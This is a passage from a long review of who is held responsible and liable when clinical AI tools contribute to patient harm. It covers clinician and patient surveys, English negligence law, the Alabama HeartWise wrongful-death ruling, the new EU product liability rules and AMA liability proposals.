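Doctors mostly consider themselves responsible for decisions made with AI. Several participants in the cancer study firmly believed they were responsible, because the software only supports them and they have to verify its results. A small number thought this was still unclear. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one participant said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Other physicians in those interviews thought liability might fall on their institution or the developer. A British doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* pointed out that doctors sign the treatment orders, but wondered how much of the blame for bad advice belongs to the developers.

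People who build the software tend to agree that the clinician is responsible. *Bridging perspectives* (Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki, 2026) compares late-2024 interviews with five AI experts and four doctors in Finland, chosen for their experience with medical AI. Most of the experts said that professionals have final responsibility because regulations assign it to them. Most of the doctors thought they should keep it because they had limited trust in AI. More reliable software would weaken the doctors' reason but not the experts', which would hold until the regulations changed.

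Some of the experts added that responsibility may move back to the developer if it hasn't trained doctors properly or made clear when they should use a tool. This could happen fairly often, judging by the doctors' complaints. One said that AI experts can't teach clinicians what the software does and doesn't do. Another had worked on a project where the hospital had to test and introduce the software without support from its supplier. But three of the four doctors answered by email, and the interviewer asked no follow-up questions, so it's hard to tell what each person meant by "responsible".

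Nurses and patients seem less certain than doctors about who is accountable. *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* cites six papers in which nurses worried about unclear accountability for errors. Students in *Nursing Students' Perspectives on Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Clinical Practice and Training* feared being blamed for an AI system's mistake even if they had followed every guideline. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* reports that patients don't know whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician is accountable. Doctors may be more confident because they are used to signing for decisions, whereas nurses often act on decisions others have made.

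### Who should be responsible

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked about a planned tool to help doctors decide whether a man needs a biopsy. In 2025 they surveyed 51 patients with localised prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, recruiting them through flyers, staff invitations, phone calls and visits to men recovering from surgery. They then interviewed 16 patients who had volunteered, some in groups, and 11 physicians. Seven of the physicians were among the 15 invited at the hospital, and the other four answered a call through the Belgian Society of Radiology.

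The patients wanted a physician they could identify. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were also more willing to forgive a physician's error than an AI system's, and saw the physician as someone who could explain what had happened. Similarly, patients in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* mostly wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress. These patients wanted someone to be accountable more than they wanted someone to blame. A physician could be accountable even in the altered CT case, where nobody did anything wrong.

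The Liège physicians accepted responsibility, but pointed out that they don't control how the software is designed or works. One radiologist said it would be better if developers took responsibility, because software that radiologists must supervise and answer for is "not worth the money". Interviewers would need to ask separately about responsibility for a report and responsibility for the software's design.

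Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the way they asked about responsibility may partly explain why participants focused on physicians. Their interview guide asked patients whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, leaving out the hospital.

*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Netherlands, found even stronger support for the clinician's responsibility among cardiologists. The tool, ARGUS, uses health records to identify patients with chest complaints who probably don't have coronary artery disease and may not need a scan. The team interviewed 20 patients already taking part in the wider ARGUS research and 11 cardiologists, two of them still in training. They approached the cardiologists personally or through a professional forum. No patient refused, which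 suggests the patients were well disposed to the project. The interviews date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

Ten of the 11 cardiologists and 11 of the 20 patients thought the clinician should be fully responsible. Some cardiologists still doubted that this was fair or workable when an algorithm is opaque and sometimes wrong. The suggestions to share responsibility came mainly from patients. Four wanted the clinician to be responsible for using and interpreting the tool, and the developer to be responsible for the algorithm and its results. Three thought the clinician should answer for the algorithm's mistakes but the patient has final responsibility for the medical decision. One patient chose the developer alone and another chose the algorithm itself.

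One cardiologist made an exception for cases where a rule dictated one action for scores above 6 and another for scores below it. The cardiologist would then no longer be responsible, because the rule would leave them no choice. This exception closely follows the control condition.

A patient in the same study argued, more practically, that doctors with ultimate responsibility will "stay alert". The experiments on clinicians give this little support. It may still be a good reason to hold a doctor responsible for the decision, but it rests on a prediction about how doctors will behave, not on what they deserve.

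### How the question affects the answer

The largest survey shows how much depends on the wording. Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026), in *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, questioned 476 endoscopists, whom they reached through a professional newsletter and personal emails in early 2023. That summer they put a nearly identical question to 1,237 members of the public through an online research platform, with over 200 people from each of six continents. The paper calls this second group patients, but only about a quarter had ever been gastroenterology patients. Everyone chose one answer about a medical error made while using AI for decision support:

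| Who should bear it | Public ("held liable") | Endoscopists ("held responsible") |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Hospital | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| AI manufacturer | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Insurance company | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Other | 1.9% | 10.1% |

The public was about four times as likely as the endoscopists to choose the hospital. Doctors may overlook how much a hospital decides. The different wording may also explain part of the result, because "liable" suggests paying compensation, which a hospital can do more easily than a doctor.

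Of the same members of the public, 92.3% also agreed that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision when AI assists. At least 582 respondents, or 47%, must therefore have both agreed with that statement and chosen someone other than the endoscopist as liable for an error. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because respondents may have wanted the doctor to make the decision and the hospital or manufacturer to pay if the software misled the doctor.

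A smaller survey in London has the same ambiguity. For *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 outpatients who had come for scans in late 2023 and early 2024. Of these, 71% thought doctors should be responsible if AI is used for medical decisions, and 9% disagreed. Maclean and colleagues interpret this as opposition to AI that makes decisions by itself. The result could equally mean that doctors should answer for whatever the AI does. Someone who only opposed AI making decisions by itself might not blame a radiologist for a software error that was hard to spot.

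People spread responsibility more widely when they can choose several answers. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026, through professional organisations, mailing lists and publicly available addresses. About half were dental professionals, and the rest were lawyers, forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. For an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. These figures total 155%, so respondents named an average of about 1.5 of these three parties.

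Lawyers were more than twice as likely as dental professionals to name the institution (45.7% against 20.1%). They may have been thinking of the rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence. Many dentists work in small practices, where the institution and the clinician can be nearly the same, so hospital doctors might answer differently. Only two of the 21 forensic physicians named the institution, but that sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the profession.

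Shared responsibility is a popular answer when surveys offer it as a single option. In *Preparing future dentists for artificial intelligence*, 73.2% of dental trainees in China said that developers, doctors and medical organisations should share responsibility for AI errors. This result doesn't show whether they meant equal shares, or whether they thought a doctor who had carefully checked the output should bear any responsibility. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found little evidence about who physicians think should be legally responsible, and no consensus.

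In a British survey, *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if AI worked on children's scans without human supervision. They didn't choose between the hospital and the developer, so some may have wanted to hold both responsible. Still, many people seem to look to the hospital when no clinician is there to take responsibility.

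American doctors distinguish responsibility for a decision from responsibility for the AI tool. *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* surveyed about 100 of them on who should be responsible for regulating healthcare AI. Respondents could choose several answers, and 76% chose the federal government, 49% chose individual hospital systems, and only 25% thought individual providers should be responsible for the AI models they used. This is consistent with the Liège physicians' complaint.

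### Accepting responsibility and accepting liability

A doctor who says "the responsibility is mine" may not mean that they accept liability for damages. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 1,419 American physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians put them at the top, about twice the share expected from random rankings. Monitoring of AI tools after they reach the market came second, at 3.4.

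The ranking doesn't show what physicians want from a clear framework. They might want a rule that protects doctors, or one that tells them what to insure against. The 2023 survey gives more of a hint. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* reports that physicians' three main conditions for adopting AI were assurance that they wouldn't be liable for AI models' errors, malpractice insurance that covers such errors, and privacy for patient data. In 2026, cover under standard malpractice insurance was still among the top requirements.

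Physicians want more control. In the 2026 survey, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for adopting it. If a hospital involved its radiologists in choosing a bleed detector and setting its threshold, their control would better match the responsibility they already accept. They would also find it harder to claim later that they had no part in the settings.

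### What clinicians say they would do in a disagreement

Nine of the 20 Dutch patients and five of the 11 cardiologists said that a professional should always check the software's output and be free to reject it. One cardiologist said they would "always overrule the system" if they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

Overruling ARGUS on a gut feeling usually sounds cautious, because it means ordering another scan after a reassuring result. The radiologist in the original CT case instead overruled a warning, which removed a safeguard. Cardiologists might trust their gut feeling less readily when it calls for fewer tests than when it calls for more. Drogt and colleagues also warn that doctors can dismiss AI too quickly, and that a doctor's intuition may reflect a bias, such as the idea that heart disease mainly affects men.

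Other clinicians are less confident about disagreeing with the software. The physicians interviewed about psychiatry worried about their legal position if their assessment differed from its recommendation. One gave the example of a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the doctor gets a different impression from talking to the patient.

Henderson Betkus, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, recruited 228 nurses in 2023, mainly through nursing organisations. Of the 202 who answered, 157 (77.7%) worried about their professional accountability if they accepted a wrong AI recommendation, and 149 (73.8%) if they dismissed a correct one. If the same 202 nurses answered both questions, at least 104 worried about both. Smith and colleagues describe the same dilemma, but the mock-jury experiments suggest that dismissing correct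 advice carries more legal risk for a doctor. Nurses who expect equal blame either way may therefore misjudge their legal risk, although jurors might judge nurses differently from doctors.

Patients may never learn that their physician disagreed with the software. Some Liège physicians worried that showing patients the software's false alarms would cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures, especially when the physician disagreed with the result. A radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Patients were divided. One compared the software to a plumber's tools, while another wanted to know when it had influenced the physician's opinion. Sparing patients needless worry is a good reason not to tell them, but patients who don't know about a warning can't ask why the doctor rejected it.

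People's statements about disagreements are weak evidence of what they will do. The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues showed that clinicians often accept advice they don't much trust. The Romanian survey calls for similar caution, since 74.0% said they would refrain from using AI if legal liability was unclear, but most American physicians use it while calling for clearer liability rules. However, the countries differ, and much of the American use is for summaries and paperwork, where a mistake may seem less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

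### Experience with real tools

Many of these participants were judging a tool they had never used. Only four of the 51 Liège patients said AI had played a part in their diagnosis, and another 12 weren't sure. Neither the Liège tool nor ARGUS was in routine use at the time of the interviews.

Seven of the 11 Liège physicians had used some kind of AI at work, and the radiologists had specific complaints. One said the software saved no time because they still read scans the same way as before, but felt pressure to adopt it for fear that the department would "miss the boat". Another worried that the software always gives an answer, even when a doctor would admit to being unsure. The Finnish doctors who complained about poor training and support were also speaking from experience. These accounts suggest that people who have used a tool notice failures by the hospital and the supplier that people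 imagining one may not think of.

Experience might also reduce anxiety about accountability. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) combines four surveys in which between 12% and 85% of respondents raised this concern. In one British survey, 28% of respondents were familiar with AI and 85% were concerned about accountability. In another, 77% were familiar and only 19% were concerned. However, a Dutch survey found about as much familiarity as the first British one but much less concern (35%), so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. People who are familiar with AI also may not have used it on patients, and people who worry about AI may avoid learning about it.

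A better study would question the same clinicians before their hospital introduced an AI tool, after a year of use, and again after a serious error. The last stage would probably matter most, because accepting responsibility is much harder after a family has complained and a lawyer has advised the doctor to say nothing than in an interview about a future tool. Complaint files and letters of apology could show who answered for the error, though they wouldn't prove who deserved blame.

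### Whether accepting responsibility closes the gap

Doctors' willingness to accept responsibility seems to count against Matthias's view that nobody could justly bear it, but how much depends on what they are accepting. If they mean that they will explain a decision to the patient, their answers are good evidence that patients will often have someone to question. This makes what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a moral accountability gap less likely, although a physician still can't explain an output that nobody understands.

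Their answers are much weaker evidence about blame, because people can blame themselves for things they couldn't have prevented, as the lorry driver might. The Liège physicians accepted responsibility while saying that they lacked control over the software. Matthias could therefore say that they are taking on a burden nobody deserves, or that they are becoming liability sinks.

Followers of Strawson would give the interviews more weight. Doctors and patients largely agree that the doctor should answer for the decision, which suggests that the ordinary practice of holding doctors responsible has survived the arrival of AI. That practice could still be unfair, and the cardiologists who doubted that they could fairly bear full responsibility were questioning whether it suits this kind of software.

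Doctors also accept responsibility most readily where a responsibility gap is least likely. They say they are responsible because they check the AI's output and make the decision, which gives them some control. That reasoning doesn't apply to software that clears mammograms without a radiologist.

The patients' answers support one part of the case for a responsibility gap, which is that people want someone to be responsible. The patient who said that there must be a physician behind the decision was calling for this, but that demand doesn't ensure that someone will always meet the conditions for blame.

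The surveys were poorly suited to finding people who believe in a responsibility gap. Ahmad and colleagues didn't offer "nobody" as an answer, so respondents who thought nobody was responsible would have had to choose "other", the same answer as those who wanted several parties to share responsibility equally. Researchers could describe both versions of the CT case and ask who should explain the injury, who should pay for it and who deserves blame, with "nobody" as an option for each question. A radiologist might offer to explain the injury in the altered case but still answer "nobody" when asked who deserves blame.

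## Court cases, liability law and professional policy

Even if the radiologist in the altered CT case offers an explanation, someone may have to pay for years of care for the patient. To get that money through a court, the family must show that someone is liable. What they must prove depends on whether they claim that a person was careless, that the hospital was badly run, or that the software was defective.

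### Suing over the missed bleed

Most families would start with a negligence claim. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts apply negligence law to doctors. Under the 1957 ruling in *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 ruling in *Bolitho* allows a court to reject that opinion if it has no logical basis.

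The radiologist in the original case could therefore call colleagues to testify that they would have dismissed the flag too. The family's lawyer could reply that this practice is illogical if one overruled flag in twenty is correct and the next step is t-PA. Berz cites *Marriott*, a 1999 case in which even a small chance of serious harm made a decision not to refer a patient indefensible.

The family can also sue the hospital. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain that an English hospital must pay for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability), but only if the family proves that an employee was negligent. Alternatively, the family can claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance in how it trained its staff.

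In a product liability claim, the family sues the developer. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The family still has to prove the defect, and one missed bleed isn't enough, because even a good detector misses some.

| Claim | Original case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the radiologist | Plausible, because a correct flag gave a reason to look again | Fails, because no competent radiologist could have seen the bleed |
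| Vicarious liability of the hospital | Succeeds if the claim about the radiologist does | Fails for the same reason |
| The hospital's own negligence | Plausible if the threshold or poor training led the radiologist to dismiss the flag | Fails if no reasonable test would have exposed the quirk |
| Product liability of the developer | Weak, because the software was right; the family would have to blame its warnings or false alarms | The best claim left, if the court counts the quirk as a defect |

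In the altered case, the developer might have to pay even though nobody did anything wrong. Defenders of strict liability usually justify it by saying that the company profits from the product and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. Neither reason implies that the company deserves blame.

A person can also be liable for negligence without being blameworthy. Courts compare everyone with a competent professional and, as Berz explains, make no allowance for inexperience. A newly qualified radiologist who does their best on a first night shift but misses a bleed that a competent colleague would have seen is still liable.

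A radiologist can also deserve blame without being liable. One who dismisses every flag without looking deserves blame each time, but at the low-threshold hospital about two in three flagged patients have no bleed, so most of them have no grounds to sue.

### The heart-screening case in Alabama

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) mentions a wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. According to the article, the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judges' reasoning, given in full in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), was more complicated.

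In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic ran a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software, which classified each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

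Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's owners testified that its ultrasound technician had taken the measurements and that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. The owner also said he didn't think HeartWise received the images. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health in September. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

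His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. A judge ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial judge to rule on it |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that HeartWise's website helped persuade Sampson to go |
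| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | Sampson saw the sign and brochure there only after arriving for his appointment |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Several reasons, one of them the licence |

Under the licence agreement, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used the agreement to determine each party's tasks. The doctors had to interpret the results and decide whether to send Sampson to a cardiologist. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply software with accurate protocols.

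In her complaint, Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of failures in work that was the doctors' job, such as interpreting the ultrasound. She didn't allege that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either. On appeal, she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she hadn't alleged that in her complaint, and her experts hadn't testified to it. Her own cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic shouldn't have put a 29-year-old through it. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he added. The court also held that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, but she had conceded that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise.

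The Axios account therefore correctly gives one of the reasons the court rejected one of the two claims against the developer, but it omits the fraud claim, which the licence did not block. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", while its lawyers told the court that the programme didn't diagnose anything. The court allowed the fraud claim to continue without considering whether the advertising was false or had caused the death. One justice would have rejected the claim because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the clinic from his sister, a nurse, and hadn't ticked the box for the internet.

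The decision may also protect developers less than it seems to. Alicia Sampson relied on an earlier case about a vending machine that electrocuted a child at a hotel. The court in that case accepted that a company's contract with the hotel could give the company a duty towards people whom a mistake might foreseeably injure. The judges in the HeartWise case agreed that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. A family with evidence that a developer's software wrongly classified results as normal would be making a claim that Sampson never made.

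Nothing in the opinion suggests that the software learned from data while in use. A HeartWise representative testified that the software applied screening protocols that a doctor at the University of Minnesota had developed. It was therefore much more like Matthias's ordinary machine than his lift, and we can learn little from the case about how a court would treat an opaque model.

The case is still a good example of the problem of many hands. The clinic enrolled a young man in a programme meant for older people, nobody looked at his ultrasound images, a nurse reassured him, and a company's advertising may have led his family to expect too much. Asking Thompson's questions about what each person did and should have known would do much to establish who was responsible, without any appeal to a responsibility gap.

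The case also complicates Danaher's distinction between compensation and punishment. In Alabama, a family can recover only punitive damages for a wrongful death, so a court there can't simply compensate the family and leave punishment aside.

Alicia Sampson could perhaps have made a product liability claim against HeartWise. According to the law firm Bradley (2019), Alabama law requires manufacturers to make products reasonably safe for their intended use, but doesn't make them insurers against all harm. Such a claim is harder to make against a hospital. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) describes the case of a man whose wife died after a contaminated infusion. The Alabama Supreme Court (2024) let him bring product claims against the hospital, but held that he must still show a breach of the medical standard of care. The same requirement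 would presumably protect an Alabama hospital that used defective diagnostic software.

### The person nearest to the harm

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that in both cases people focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to how the systems were designed.

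The liability sink is the legal version of this idea. Lawton and colleagues compare a clinician who absorbs liability to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a machine. In their example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make them doubt their own judgement. But guidance from the health service in England requires a clinician to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

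A patient's lawyer also has practical reasons to sue the clinician rather than the developer. Proving that a clinician made a mistake takes less evidence than proving a defect in opaque software, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. A clinician who loses can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but must prove that the developer is liable too, and the developer may have ruled out such claims in its contract.

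Drivers can be in a similar position. In many Tesla collisions, according to Lawton and colleagues, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver had formally agreed to take over whenever necessary, but no one can do so in that time.

This prediction is based on how English law works, not on a count of clinicians who have lost such cases. It also concerns fault more than money, because the hospital usually pays. The clinician still has to live with a court's finding of negligence, and Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in patient safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain the software's error.

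Suing the nearest clinician is sometimes fair. The doctors in Alabama owned the clinic and had licensed the programme, so they had far more control than a radiologist who has to use whatever the hospital buys. Calling someone a liability sink implies that other people caused the failure, and a court would have to establish that first.

Lawton and colleagues propose that software could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin. The clinician and patient could then discuss the options. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they had really made. That seems right for diabetes, but it wouldn't help the radiologist much. Lawton and colleagues say most radiology software already works this way, highlighting areas for a clinician to interpret. A bleed detector that does so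 can still have a badly chosen threshold.

### Disagreeing with software that is usually right

If software makes fewer mistakes than the average doctor, a patient's lawyer might argue that any doctor who overrules it is negligent. Berz thinks statistical superiority isn't enough to create a duty to follow the software. The published accuracy figures may not apply to the patients at the hospital in question, and software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. To win, the patient would have to show that the software's advantage was decisive for that doctor and that patient. Berz also worries that a tool that helps patients on average could do worse for minorities and people with rare conditions, and that a duty to follow it would harm them.

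She would expect doctors to use or follow a tool only if it has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England. Doctors must also know the tool's limits beforehand and be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced a particular result. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the tool's advice has to give a reason. Evidence that the training data didn't represent patients like the one being treated would be a good enough reason, but "mere unease" would not.

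Under this approach, a radiologist who recorded that the flag pointed to a faint shadow and explained why the shadow looked harmless would have a good defence even if mistaken, but one who dismissed the flag without looking would not. Berz also suggests that emergency departments could automatically refer serious disagreements to another person.

Her point about individual doctors is correct, but it could also be used against a doctor. A hospital could record what happened each time a radiologist overruled the software. If one radiologist was wrong unusually often, the statistics would describe that radiologist rather than an average doctor. The requirement for explanations of the software's output also makes more sense for a risk score than for a flagged scan, which a radiologist can check directly.

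Berz, much like Verdicchio and Perin, thinks a doctor who follows wrong advice from an endorsed tool has normally acted reasonably, unless the doctor used the tool on patients it wasn't designed for or ignored other evidence that contradicted the advice. Mock jurors, too, tended to be harder on doctors who rejected good advice than on those who accepted bad advice.

### When the records are missing

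A family may be unable to prove any of this if the hospital didn't keep the software's output. In some circumstances, an English court can hold the missing evidence against the party that should have kept it, which lawyers call drawing an adverse inference. Berz discusses two cases:

- In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. The court therefore looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence and more sceptically on the employer's.
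- In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing. The defendant had no duty to preserve it, so the judge refused to draw the inference that the claimant wanted.

Berz concludes that an inference against a hospital may depend on whether the records are missing because someone breached a duty, and whether that duty was meant to protect against this kind of loss. Laws that require hospitals to keep logs make the inference easier to justify.

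Suppose the hospital in the CT case can't say what the alert threshold was that night. If it had a duty to record the setting, a court might accept the family's claim that the threshold produced far too many false alarms. This gives hospitals a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't show what the threshold was. If the setting was in fact sensible, the hospital would be liable for a bad decision that nobody had made, although it would deserve some criticism for losing the evidence.

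Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Berz doubts that this will often work for AI. Even well-tested software makes mistakes, so an error doesn't show that anyone was careless, and the doctrine works best when one defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

### The new European rules on defective products

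Product liability law in England and Wales follows a European directive from 1985, and Lawton and colleagues explain why it is poorly suited to AI. Software supplied without hardware probably isn't a "product". Courts judge a product by its condition when the producer supplied it, so changes from later updates or learning don't count. The producer also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

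The European Union has replaced that directive with a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must bring their national laws into line by that date, but the law in England won't change. Products already on the EU market stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification, which can include a software update, may bring a product under the new ones.

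Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. Developers can be liable for defects they introduce through updates and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

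Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together and reached almost the opposite conclusion. European legislators have separated the two, so a developer can now owe compensation for an AI system's unpredictable behaviour without anyone deciding that the developer deserves blame.

The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

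A further presumption could matter more for AI. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In the altered CT case, the family could ask for the developer's test results and records of similar failures at other hospitals. If these showed that the software had learned to overlook a certain kind of bleed, a court might well find it defective. But a missed bleed might not count as a defect if it was one of the few misses the developer had warned about.

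The developer might still escape liability by arguing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The new directive keeps this old defence, although member states can restrict it. The defence is narrower than a claim to have taken reasonable care. If a test would have exposed the quirk but was so expensive that no reasonable company would have run it, the developer wouldn't be blameworthy for skipping it, but could be liable because the defect was discoverable. If no known method could have revealed the defect, the defence might succeed and the family could be left with nobody to sue.

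The directive may also make clinicians less likely to become liability sinks. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to an injury, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which can then try to recover part of it from anyone else liable. This wouldn't help the radiologist in the original case, where the software was right.

A companion proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people with fault-based claims, including some against users of AI systems. Berz notes that it has since been withdrawn. It would probably have done little for the family in the CT case, because its drafters thought that cases where a doctor acts on an AI system's advice raised no special difficulties. Berz disputes that view.

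Without it, a European patient will often find it easier to get evidence from the developer than from the hospital that chose the threshold, because national negligence law still governs most claims against hospitals. Berz thinks national courts could reduce this difference. She cites *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 ruling by the EU's highest court, as support for letting claimants rely on circumstantial evidence when direct proof is unavailable.

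### What American doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

Physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey ranked clear liability rules as their top priority. In October, the AMA published a framework titled *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities because physicians don't control much of how AI is built and deployed. The AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a lawsuit over the developer's mistake.

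*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the AMA's general principle that accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This fits the knowledge and control conditions well. In the CT case, the developer would answer for the testing, the hospital for the threshold, and the radiologist for the report. If everyone knew these duties in advance, it would be easier to say afterwards who had neglected one. The framework could therefore prevent some moral gaps as well as settle who pays. But there would still be no one to blame in the altered case, where they all did their duty.

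In November, the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It wants hospitals and insurers to share responsibility for harmful errors made by products they require doctors to use. The AMA had already asked policymakers to divide liability appropriately and to limit physicians' share of it.

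The proposed protection would probably not cover the radiologist in the original CT case, because the radiologist's report led to the injury and the software was right. It would cover the radiologist in the altered case, but that radiologist would win under ordinary negligence law without it. The protection would matter most when the software misses a bleed that a competent radiologist should have seen. Whether a careless radiologist would escape liability in that case depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require an independent look at every scan, a radiologist who skipped it hasn't used the product as intended, but if they are vague, the law could protect a radiologist who deserves blame.

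The AMA's position also helps developers in court, because the more doctors insist that the decision is theirs, the easier it is for a developer to argue the same. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. HeartWise made a similar distinction in its defence when it compared its software to an X-ray, which doctors order and interpret using their own judgement.

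Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the software performs, because its flaws can be hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, doesn't want the FDA to impose monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions are reasonable, but if both sides avoided the work, nobody would count the software's errors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call that an active responsibility gap. Hospitals can't leave all the monitoring to the developer, because they are the ones who find out what happened to the patients.

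Hospitals are currently in a weaker position than AI companies. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a Newsweek conference that healthcare providers are the liable party in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

### Sharing the cost of accidents

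Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pool the risk by paying into an insurance scheme that covers harm from AI, with contributions based on a statistical estimate of the risk. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a one-in-twenty chance every year of facing a $3 million claim over a bleed detector. On average, the pool would face five claims a year, costing $15 million, so each hospital would pay $150,000 and no single hospital or clinician would have to bear a $3 million loss.

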